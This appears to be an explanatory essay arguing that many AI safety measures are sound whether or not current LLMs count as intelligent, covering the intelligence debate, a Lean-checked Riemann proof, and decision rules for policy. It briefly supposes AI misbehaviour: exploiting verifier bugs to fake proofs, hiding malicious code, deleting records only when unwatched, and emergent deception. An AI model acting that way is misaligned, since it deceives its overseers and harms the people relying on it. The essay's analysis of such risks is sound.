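# AI safety priorities that hold whether or not current AI counts as intelligent

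## The dispute over whether current AI is intelligent

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work for which people need intelligence, and to the research field that builds them. The current dispute is mostly about large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train an LLM on a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. LLMs now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems. People who accept all of these facts still dispute whether LLMs are intelligent.

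Governments, companies and research funders meanwhile have to decide what to spend on AI safety. This covers both technical research on getting AI systems to behave as people intend and governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company rules that surround the technology. Someone who regards an LLM as an elaborate autocomplete and someone who regards it as a new kind of mind may agree on more of this spending than either expects. Finding out where they agree requires knowing exactly what they disagree about.

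The *deflationary view* is that current AI systems lack intelligence or understanding and are better described as statistical tools or imitations. The *expansive view* is that they are intelligent in a full sense, or close to it. Both camps often argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), informally a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, though they also dispute the definition.

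### The expansive case

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They begin by observing that people judge a colleague's understanding by what the colleague says and does and the problems he or she can solve, without looking inside the colleague's head. The next step in their argument, quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, is that no single test is conclusive for people or machines, but evidence accumulates.

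Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. One compares the hypotheses that could account for an observation and accepts the one that explains it best. A student who keeps solving unfamiliar problems in algebra, law and carpentry might have had the answers in advance every time, but is more likely to be bright.

By general intelligence the authors mean breadth and depth together: ability across domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and strong performance within each. Johnson, who wrote up the commentary for the University of California, lists what they do not require. A generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every subject, work the way a brain works or outdo humans. They then sort the evidence into tiers of rising difficulty:

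- The Turing-test tier takes basic literacy and adequate conversation. Alan Turing asked in 1950 whether a machine could pass for a human in written conversation, and in a study from March 2025 judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.
- The expert tier takes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
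- The superhuman tier takes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They judged that the best LLMs had reached the Turing-test and expert tiers by early 2026. They did not require the superhuman tier because few humans ever reach it.

Much of the commentary answers objections. Critics say that LLMs lack agency, since they form no goals of their own and act only when a user sets them a task. Chen and colleagues agree, but argue that intelligence does not require agency, because an oracle that answered questions accurately but never spoke unprompted would still be intelligent. Critics also say that LLMs have no bodies. Chen and colleagues reply that people would credit intelligence to an alien who spoke to them only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

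Readers of Daily Nous pushed back on both answers. Will Conner pointed out that people who tie intelligence to a body are often really thinking of the ability to adapt to feedback from an environment, and that Hawking had a body and goals of his own. Daniel Story noticed that the definition shifts. If AGI means doing almost every cognitive task a human can do, and controlling a body is one of those tasks, then the alien on the radio is intelligent without having AGI. Story's objection seems right to the extent that the commentary uses a demanding definition to make its conclusion exciting and a looser one to defend it. The objection does not undermine the looser claim that LLMs have a broad and fairly deep intelligence.

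The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the same discussion, attacked the inference. A large enough look-up table, which pairs every possible input with a stored reply, could pass any typed test, and no one would call it intelligent, so outputs alone can never establish intelligence. When people credit another human with intelligence, they also know that person has a brain like theirs. They know that a computer came about in a completely different way, and Maudlin thinks it is good reasoning to take that into account. His logic is hard to fault, but it weakens the case for intelligence less than it might seem to, because Chen and colleagues need only show that intelligence explains the behaviour better than the available rivals, and no one proposes that an LLM is a look-up table. The rival explanation that matters is the LLM's actual machinery, which Maudlin does regard as unintelligent.

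### The deflationary case

Some deflationists reject the question. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and three co-authors coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project because they needed one name for a mix of research problems and wanted some distance from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. Today people apply it to systems that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech, match photographs of faces and generate text. Bender argues that sharing a name makes these look like a single thing that can learn flexibly, when in fact they are separate systems, each built for its purpose. In Bender's view, appealing to human intelligence does not make the term coherent either, because that concept is ill-defined and rooted in race science.

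This is a good argument against sentences like "AI can fold proteins and beat grandmasters". It is weaker when applied to a single LLM, which can translate, write code and discuss number theory. Bender would presumably answer that such a model still does only one thing, which is to produce synthetic text.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accept the question as posed and answer no in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They mainly criticize the use of benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks on which developers score their models. Developers can raise a model's score by training it on a benchmark, or on closely similar data, without a matching improvement in its real-world performance. The three writers cite medical studies in which models kept answering accurately after researchers removed key inputs, and became unstable after small changes to the questions. They also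 describe an experiment in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models tended to give confident verdicts. The writers prefer older definitions of AGI, which required robust and flexible competence in new situations, and they see no sign that anyone has built a system that meets them.

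*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines this style of argument, which it calls the robustness strategy. (Two of the four authors work at Google, which sells LLMs.) The argument is that a model with some cognitive capacity should do well on every kind of task for which that capacity is enough. If the model fails at one such task, one should be less confident that it has the capacity, and look for another explanation of its successes, such as memorized answers. The paper compares this to the case of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's.

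Some people accept that failures on simple questions could show that LLMs cannot reason, but doubt that the usual examples do, because a failure can have other causes. LLMs were well known for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". But an LLM receives the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters, so the mistake resembles bad eyesight more than bad reasoning. Another example is an old riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother, and LLMs still gave it when people rewrote the riddle so that the mother was already dead. Many people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. They answer two, although the Ark was Noah's, and psychologists do not conclude from this that they cannot reason.

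A harder problem is that anyone using the strategy must say how far a model may depart from human performance before it no longer counts as having the capacity. The answer depends on a theory of the capacity, and there is no agreed theory. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence (2026)* similarly warns that odd errors do not by themselves rule out outstanding general intelligence, and that excellent results on one type of task do not establish broad ability.

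These replies defend the claim that a model *has* a capacity, but they don't help a person who depends on its answer. If a model misreads a prescription because of how it splits words into tokens, the patient is no better off than if the model had no concept of a prescription.

The other deflationary strategy starts from how LLMs are made and how they work. *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a short reply to the *Nature* commentary, objects that the commentary compares humans and LLMs by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. Vannacci argues that only the human mind is a black box in the relevant sense. Engineers designed and built LLMs and know their operating principle, the statistical optimization of token prediction, even if the internal complexity makes individual outputs hard to trace. On this view, that mechanism is enough to explain what LLMs do, without adding understanding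 or intelligence. To establish AGI, someone would have to find behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain.

Grzankowski and colleagues had already answered arguments of this form the year before. They say such an argument works only if accepting the mechanical explanation means giving up the mental one, and only if the mechanical explanation is also the better of the two. The first condition is doubtful. Neurons explain why a person reaches for a glass of water, and so does thirst, and few people think that one explanation cancels the other. Predicting the next token does not obviously exclude reasoning either, since completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is itself a small reasoning task. On the second condition, the mechanical explanation is simpler, but it fits every output equally well and so predicts nothing. The hypothesis that a model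 can keep track of other people's beliefs at least implies that the model will pass further tests of that ability.

Any physical system whose workings were fully known would fail Vannacci's standard for intelligence, including the human brain if neuroscience ever explained it completely. People would then no longer count as intelligent, only because they had come to understand themselves, so the standard can hardly be right.

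A stricter version of the strategy holds that a mind requires a certain history. In 2021 Bender and three co-authors argued that LLM text has no communicative intent behind it, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Their term "stochastic parrots" became the slogan of the deflationary side. Grzankowski and colleagues respond that a model might well learn to represent readers' states of mind while it learns to predict their words, especially when developers go on to train it on human preferences. They add that cognitive science is too young to say which histories a mind requires. They do concede that training on countless human descriptions of inner experience plausibly explains in full why LLMs can produce such descriptions. They allow that LLMs may have beliefs and desires in a thin sense, as internal states that carry content and play the right causal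 role, but they advise much more caution about consciousness.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and both sides of the dispute had to account for it. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Roughly, it states that there are about as many primes up to *n* as one would expect if each whole number *x* had an independent 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime, with an error that never grows much beyond the square root of *n*. Alpöge published no readable paper, only 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which every step of an argument is explicit enough for a computer to check.

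The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Volunteers had confirmed that Mathlib's formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Alpöge had said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Alpöge later called that figure a joke and put the length at about 60,000 pages.

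In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) bet that the proof would stand before it was certified. His title is ironic, since calling these systems parrots no longer tells anyone much about what they can do. He was most struck by the pace. At dinner the night before, he had told someone not to be sure that such a proof was still years away.

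Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it had anything to do with AGI. He argued that AGI would not have needed an exceptional mathematician to guide the work for months. He added that the work relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which hundreds of people had spent years building and which is of little use in biology or business, and that a computer can check a proof but very little outside mathematics can be checked that way. Marcus compared the result to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which used a method that turned out not to generalize to much else.

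The point about guidance is the weakest of these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the announcement at length. In it, Alpöge takes credit for guiding the pair from a simplified "toy" setting to the right analogous situation, but says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Other results needed much less guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a digest of the reactions, notes that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted the proof with the hundreds of results OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The point about checking is much stronger, and it does not depend on how Alpöge and Claude divided the work.

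De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that for most of history, proving a theorem meant grasping the ideas that make it true, and a proof was something mathematicians could share, discuss and check for themselves. A formal proof requires none of that. The magazine that published the article summarizes its thesis as a new definition under which a proof must give people insight, and the AI "proofs" so far do not qualify. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) had similarly argued that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do its job in mathematics. Aaronson partly agrees, and expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which may take years. But these arguments concern what human readers understand, so an unreadable proof, though disappointing to mathematicians, is no evidence either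 way about whether Claude understood anything.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against the suspicion that LLMs only repeat what they have memorized, since there was no accepted proof to memorize. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had remarked that some of the Paul Erdős problems solved by AI had stayed open because few mathematicians had worked on them, but that is not true of the Riemann hypothesis. For Chen and colleagues, the proof is a result in the superhuman tier, which they had not required, though it was a joint result. It does not weaken Vannacci's argument, because LLMs produce every output, including any proof, by token prediction. The part of the deflationary case that rests on what LLMs fail to do shrinks as they improve, but the dispute continues because the rest concerns what kind of thing an LLM is.

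### Four questions behind one word

*Turing cycles (2026)*, another reply to the *Nature* commentary, finds some faults in the commentary's argument and a bigger one in the question it addresses. The word "intelligent" combines several questions, and separating four of them is useful for decisions about safety.

One question is about *capability*, or what a system can do at its best, by whatever method. The Riemann proof is evidence about capability, and Marcus and Aaronson barely differ on this question. *Reliability* is how consistently a system does a task correctly across repeated tries and small changes. A single success after months of work is almost no evidence about reliability. When OpenAI released its October results, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate. He allowed that the system might be a real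 step toward AGI or might have no generality at all.

Vannacci, Maudlin, and Grzankowski and colleagues are arguing about understanding. Better scores will not settle the argument, because the parties disagree about what would count as evidence.

The last question is how fast AI will change society, and people's answers to it do not follow from their answers to the others. *Rumors of AGI's arrival* cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that automation by AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called the Riemann hypothesis the warning sign that people had most often named in advance. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods should generalize to anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Marcus and Yudkowsky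 therefore agree that the mathematics worked because a machine could check the answers, and neither needs a theory of understanding to make his case. They disagree about how much of what matters can be checked this way, with Marcus thinking of contracts and medicine and Yudkowsky of AI research.

Mixed positions are common when the questions are considered separately. Marcus thinks highly of AI's abilities in mathematics but is skeptical about nearly everything else. Chen and colleagues credit current AI with intelligence, but they treat hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, as a real fault that an intelligent system can have, much as intelligent humans can have false memories. An economist could believe that LLMs understand every word they produce and still expect offices to take decades to reorganize around them. Yudkowsky's warning would be just as serious if LLMs understood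 nothing.

None of the four questions is about *alignment*, which is how far a system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. A capable system can reliably do something nobody wanted. The people who checked the Riemann proof took that possibility seriously. Lean has had bugs that let through proofs of 0 = 1, and Aaronson thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws to "prove" a falsehood, although he saw no sign of it here. The Lean and Mathlib communities could take precautions without first deciding whether Claude understood number theory. They ran their checkers on an inert export of the proof, where any malicious code hidden in the original files could not reach them.

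## Why a safety measure can be sound on both views

The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof would have wanted the same protection against malicious code whether it came from a scheming machine or a mindless one. Many safety measures are like this, and the reason fits into a short argument:

1. The harm an AI system causes depends on what it does and where people use it.
2. Once those facts are fixed, whether the system counts as intelligent makes no difference to how much harm to expect.
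3. A measure aimed at those facts therefore needs no verdict on intelligence.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, an LLM that can operate software on its own, to manage its appointment records, and the agent deletes a week of them. The damage depends on how many patients had appointments, how soon the staff notice and whether there is a backup. A deflationist would say a text predictor had produced a bad string of commands, while someone with the expansive view would say the agent had made a bad decision. The patients miss the same appointments either way, and both would want the hospital to keep backups and have a person approve deletions.

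In the notation of probability, let H be the harm, F the facts about behaviour and use, and I the verdict on intelligence. The second premise is then

E(H | F, I) = E(H | F)

In words, someone who knows the facts should not change their estimate of the harm when they learn the verdict. This allows intelligence to affect harm, but only through what the system does. F must also include what the system *would* do in circumstances that haven't come up yet. An agent that deletes records at random and one that deletes them only when nobody is watching could have the same history so far, but spot checks would work much better against the first.

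The premise covers harm to people, so there is one clear exception. If an AI system could itself suffer, what kind of thing it is would matter directly, regardless of what it did to anyone else.

Some people who work on catastrophic risks from AI avoid the word "intelligence" when they discuss those risks, because listeners tend to hear it as a claim about consciousness, or to think of mathematics rather than persuasion, which may be the more dangerous skill. "Capability" raises fewer of these problems. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) praises a similar distinction by the researcher Andrew Critch, who separates generally intelligent AI from "prepotent" AI. Prepotent AI is, roughly, AI that would transform the world in ways humanity could not stop, and a system could meet that definition without having a mind.

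*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) makes a more formal argument, based on a curve of a model's success rate against task difficulty. Two models with the same average score can have very different curves. One may fail only on the hardest tasks while the other fails on trivial ones, and a user needs to know which is which. Once the whole curve is known, the paper argues, a hidden quantity called intelligence "adds nothing" to it. This applies the second premise to performance instead of harm. But no one ever has the whole curve, so people have to guess from a model's results on some tasks how it will do on the rest.

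### Capabilities that come together

One drawback of the advice to talk about capabilities is that it makes it sound as if developers choose each ability separately, so a listener may reasonably ask why anyone would build an AI that is good at deception. But developers may get deception without trying to. A chess program that learns to win also learns to set traps, and a model that can predict what people believe and want has much of what it needs to mislead them. If one general ability underlies all these skills, progress in mathematics or programming is also a reason to worry about hacking and manipulation. Someone who believes in such an ability should therefore expect different things from next year's systems than someone who doesn't.

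The objection is about predicting facts that nobody has yet, so it does not strictly contradict the second premise, which is about harm once the facts are fixed. But it does restrict the conclusion, because most safety spending depends on predictions about the future. A hospital can back up its records without a theory of cognition, but designing a measure for behaviour that no one has seen yet requires a forecast, which depends on how far abilities generalize.

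There is good evidence that AI models' abilities have risen together. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. The figure was almost as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same one (0.79). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people, where the general factor, *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in test scores.

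They have also argued for a century about what *g* is. Krakauer (2026) extends that argument to LLMs in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Statistical *g* only summarizes the positive correlation among test scores, while causal *g* would be a single capacity that produces it. One can accept statistical *g* and deny causal *g*. In LLMs, the correlation has ordinary explanations. Developers train their models on overlapping data, and later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, which would make even unrelated abilities look connected.

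Krakauer also found signs that the general factor was weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The second figure comes from just four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm the change.

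Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models get better at all of them only because customers want them all and developers pay for each. Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker pattern in the scores. The models that were relatively good at operating software but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics were mostly Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, but this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

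These worlds call for different forecasts. In the deep world, dangerous abilities appear as models improve, even if nobody trains for them. In the contingent world, they appear when someone trains for them or for something close to them. The article predicts broad improvement in both worlds for as long as investment continues. Neither world is closely tied to a particular view about intelligence. A deflationist could think that better token prediction improves every skill at once, and someone with the expansive view could think that an artificial mind has to learn each skill separately, as people mostly do.

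So the objection shows that some measures require an opinion about generalization, which is a narrower question than intelligence. Evidence can address that question, although the evidence will be messy. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a person who scores six out of ten on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than one who scores four, and that every other scale for capability has a similar defect. A forecast that extends a line on a chart therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

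Beliefs about intelligence can also change the facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examined how people who have seen a model answer one question judge what else it can do, and so decide where to rely on it. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the tasks people chose to give them, because they failed where people did not expect it. A hospital that thinks of its agent as a bright colleague may give it work that no one would give to a text predictor. This is consistent with the second premise, since where people use a system is one of the facts. It also means public beliefs about intelligence are among the causes of harm, and that telling users where a model fails is useful whichever belief is right.

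### Whether an intelligent machine would know what people meant

A different challenge comes from the idea that intelligence makes a machine safe. In February 2021, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated whether the pursuit of "true AI" is an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, in the Munk Debates podcast episode *The Rise of Thinking Machines Debate*. Russell argued that it is. According to the Computing Community Consortium, he cited King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for.

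Mitchell answered Russell more than a year before the debate in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), where she wrote that discussions of superhuman AI suffer from "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence". According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on the episode, she developed the point by arguing that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean by an incomplete instruction. In her view, a machine that used up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple errand would lack the common sense of ordinary humans, and it would be a mistake to call it superhuman.

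Russell replied that a powerful system could pursue goals that are good or bad for people, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis because it treats power and goals as independent. He added that it seems very hard to write down everything people care about as a single objective for a machine.

If Mitchell is right, the second premise looks false, because learning that a system is truly intelligent would give people reason to expect less harm. On one reading, however, her claim is about the word "intelligent", and nothing counts as intelligent unless it does what people mean. People would then have to check whether a system does what they mean before calling it intelligent, so the label would add no information about the risk of harm. The commentary reads the debate in roughly this way, suggesting that Russell used "intelligent" for the power to steer the future towards many different goals,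 and Mitchell for something closer to being friendly and helpful. It adds that they should have debated whether systems with that power but without the friendliness would be dangerous.

Mitchell's claim may also be a prediction that machines that understand people will in practice do what people want. This version has more substance, and LLMs have borne out part of it, since they interpret vague requests far better than the god who took Midas's wish literally. But a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a con artist can understand a victim very well without sharing the victim's goals. A reader who responded to the commentary compared the machine to someone who learns what their parents wanted them to want and keeps their own desires anyway. How often a system follows the instructions it understands is a question about alignment, and people can study it by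 watching what the system does.

### Choosing a measure without settling the dispute

The argument so far shows that a measure can be sound on both views, but not which measure to fund. Deciding that requires a way to choose without knowing how things will turn out.

In an invented example, a government has enough money for one measure. It could do nothing, or it could require companies to meet accuracy standards for their chatbots. It could also set up incident reporting, under which companies tell a regulator when their AI systems do something harmful or unintended, or it could halt the development of more capable systems. The table gives each choice's net benefit to society in arbitrary units. The last column uses a rule explained below.

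| Measure | Gain if systems stay limited | Gain if systems become broadly capable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy rules for chatbots | 8 | 4 | 56 |
| Incident reporting | 3 | 20 | 40 |
| Halt to development | −30 | 60 | 38 |

The futures are about capability because, by the second premise, capability is what affects the harm. A deflationist who expects LLMs to take over most office work should consider the broadly capable future, even if they deny that LLMs understand any of that work.

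The least controversial way to compare measures is by *dominance*. One measure dominates another if it does at least as well in every future under consideration and better in at least one. Accuracy rules and incident reporting both dominate doing nothing. Each is therefore a *robust measure*, one that does better than doing nothing on every view under consideration, and we can see this without estimating any probabilities. But dominance doesn't rank these two against each other, because each is better in one of the futures. It also doesn't rule out the halt, which is the best choice in one future and the worst in the other.

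A cautious government might choose the measure whose worst outcome is least bad. That would be accuracy rules, whose worst result is 4, compared with 3 for reporting. The statistician Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, considered this kind of rule untenable and showed why with the example of someone who suspects their ladder is defective. Replacing the ladder loses 1 unit, while using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Under the worst-case rule, they would throw the ladder away however many tests suggested it was fine. Similarly, the government would choose accuracy rules for the sake of a single unit, without considering the 16 extra units that reporting would bring if systems became broadly capable.

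Savage's alternative was to compare each choice with the best one available in the same future. He called the difference "loss", because "regret" seemed to him too emotional a word, but *regret* is the name that stuck:

regret of a measure in a future = gain from the best measure in that future − gain from this measure in that future

If systems stay limited, accuracy rules are the best choice, with a gain of 8, so the halt has a regret of 8 − (−30) = 38. If systems become broadly capable, the halt is the best choice, with a gain of 60, so reporting has a regret of 60 − 20 = 40. *Minimax regret* means choosing the measure whose largest regret is smallest. Here that measure is the halt, even though it is the only option on the list that could leave society worse off than doing nothing.

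The halt wins by just two units. If it cost 35 instead of 30 in the limited future, its largest regret would be 43 and the rule would select reporting. The switch happens at a cost of 32, and no one could estimate the cost of halting an industry that precisely. (Savage also let people toss coins. A lottery with a 48% chance of the halt and a 52% chance of reporting would lower the largest expected regret to about 21, but few governments would be willing to settle the matter that way.)

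Minimax regret has a stranger defect, which Savage credits to the statistician Herman Chernoff. Adding an option that the rule rejects can change which of the others it selects. Suppose the government could also subsidize the rapid adoption of chatbots, for a gain of 12 if systems stay limited and a loss of 10 if they become broadly capable. The rule rejects the subsidy, whose largest regret is 70. But the subsidy raises the best possible gain in the limited future from 8 to 12, which raises the halt's largest regret from 38 to 42, so the rule now selects reporting, whose largest regret is 40. Savage compares this to a shopper who is about to buy chicken, hears that the butcher also has geese, and asks for duck. He concluded that the rule does not identify the best act, but he defended it as a rule of thumb for cases where the largest regret is small enough for everyone to live with. A regret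 of 38 is not small when the most anyone can gain is 60, so his defense gives this government little reason to follow the rule.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a book from the American research institute RAND by Robert Lempert and two colleagues, turned the idea of regret into a method for long-term policy called *robust decision making*. The book is about problems like climate change, where the people involved disagree about how the world works, how likely different futures are or what they value. It gives the example of a press association that asked 74 commentators in 1893 to describe American life in the 1990s. One predicted that businesses would communicate by electric transmission and another predicted a three-hour working day, and nobody at the time could have known which to believe.

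In robust decision making, analysts look for strategies with small regret in nearly all of a very large and varied set of futures, rather than trying to pick the right forecast. They generate the futures by computer and calculate each strategy's regret in each one, according to several sets of values. Then they search for futures in which their favourite strategies do badly, revise the strategies and search again. The book advises them to include some far-fetched futures, because leaving out an important future is a worse mistake than including an implausible one. Decision makers should end up with a strategy and know in which futures it would do badly. For the government in the example, the most useful finding would probably be that its choice depends on whether a halt costs more or less than 32.

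In RAND's sense, a robust strategy must do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, not just better than nothing. No measure in the table meets this standard. The usual remedy is an adaptive strategy, one that people design from the start to change as they learn more. For example, a company might launch a product in one test market and expand only if it sells. Similarly, the government could set up incident reporting now and decide in advance what kinds of reports would trigger a halt. If this plan gained 1 unit in the limited future and 45 in the other (invented numbers again), its largest regret would be 15, far below the largest regret of any measure in the table.

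An adaptive plan can also help people agree on what to do even if they will never persuade each other. Savage imagines two men, Peter and Paul, who have to place a joint bet on the result of a vote. Peter is certain that 55% voted in favour, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against. With no evidence, they can do no better than toss a coin, which leaves each with an expected regret of 0.5. If they can examine a random sample of 1,001 ballots and agree beforehand to bet on whichever side has the majority in it, each man's expected regret falls to about 0.0008, because each believes the sample is very unlikely to go against him.

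Savage acknowledged that once the ballots are out, one of the two will feel they have lost the prize through "a sad and improbable accident" and will want to back out of the deal. A company that agreed to a halt because it was sure the alarming reports would never come might react the same way. Savage also called the group version of his rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion has the same weight whether one member or nearly all of them hold it. Members can also gain influence by lying about what they believe.

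Robustness also depends on which futures are considered. If criminals learned from incident reports how to misuse AI systems, there might be a future in which reporting did more harm than good, and it would no longer dominate doing nothing. Even a measure that passes in every future is only shown to be better than doing nothing, and it may not be the best use of the money. Accuracy rules pass, but if systems became broadly capable, they would bring 4 units when 60 were available. Their largest regret is 56, barely better than the 60 for doing nothing. Reporting is just as robust and would bring five times as much as accuracy rules in that future, but 5 units less in the other. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely each future is, which none of these decision rules takes into account.

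## What expected value adds and where it fails

The *expected value* of a choice is its average gain across the possible futures, weighted by the probability of each future. For the government choosing among four options, let p be the probability that AI systems become broadly capable and 1 − p the probability that they stay limited. Accuracy rules gain 8 units in the limited future and 4 in the capable one, so their expected value is 8(1 − p) + 4p, or 8 − 4p. The same calculation gives 3 + 17p for incident reporting, −30 + 90p for a halt, and 0 for doing nothing.

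| p | Accuracy rules | Incident reporting | Halt to development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 4.7 | −21 |
| 0.3 | 6.8 | 8.1 | −3 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 13.2 | 24 |

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The *break-even credence* of two measures is the credence p at which they have the same expected value. For reporting and accuracy rules, 3 + 17p = 8 − 4p gives p = 5/21, or about 0.24. For the halt and reporting, −30 + 90p = 3 + 17p gives p = 33/73, or about 0.45. The government should therefore choose accuracy rules if p is below 0.24, reporting if p is between 0.24 and 0.45, and the halt if p is above 0.45.

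So the government doesn't need an exact figure for p. One official might put it at 0.25 and another at 0.44, and both would choose reporting despite their large disagreement. A third who put it at 0.46 would choose differently, despite nearly agreeing with the second. Since p is about capability, a deflationist could easily put it at 0.6.

Expected value also avoids two problems with minimax regret. It favors the halt only for people who think broad capability is fairly likely, whereas minimax regret favored it for everyone. Because each measure's expected value is calculated from its own row of the payoff table, adding a bad option, such as the subsidy for chatbots, can't change the order of the others.

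### The value of finding out first

At p = 0.3, the best choice is reporting, which is worth 8.1. Suppose the government could learn which future was coming before it chose. It would pick accuracy rules in the limited future and gain 8, and it would pick the halt in the other and gain 60, for an average of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 60 = 23.6. The difference between this average and the value of reporting, 15.5 units, is the *value of information*, the most the government should give up to learn the truth first. It is nearly twice the value of reporting.

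No test can give the government certainty, so a more realistic case is a year of testing that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever future is coming. If the tests indicate danger, p rises from 0.3 to about 0.63 and the government should choose the halt. If they don't, p falls to about 0.10 and it should choose accuracy rules. This plan is worth 14.9 units, so the tests add 6.8.

Tests that were right only 55% of the time would add nothing, because p would stay between the two break-even credences after either result and the government would choose reporting anyway. The better tests would also add nothing for a government that started with a p of 0.05, because even an alarm would raise p only to about 0.17, and accuracy rules would still look best. Evidence is worth gathering when it could change the decision, so people near a break-even credence gain the most from it, and people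 who are confident in either direction may see little point in it.

For anyone less confident than that, the value of information is a reason to favour measures that produce evidence. The payoff table counts only the harm that incident reporting prevents, but the reports would also help show which future was coming. Accuracy rules for chatbots would provide much less evidence about that. The calculation assumes that the evidence arrives before the government has to choose and that nothing terrible happens in the meantime.

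People can reach a similar conclusion without relying on expected value. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject it as a basis for AI policy in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right.

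Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. By contrast, a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, so more observation is unlikely to resolve it. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI in the same category as the asteroid, because research could show whether the assumptions behind that risk hold for real systems. They suggest judging every AI policy partly by the evidence it would yield. By that test, openly released models have the advantage that outsiders can study them, while closed ones may make it easier to monitor how people use AI.

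### From a one-percent risk to a reason to act

A short argument for AI safety work uses a minimum probability instead of a full calculation:

1. Somebody will eventually build artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, because nothing rules it out in principle.
2. Nobody can be sure that it is more than ten years away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five.
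3. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive for long afterwards.
4. A credible near-term risk of extinction, or of humanity losing control of its future, calls for urgent research and precautions.

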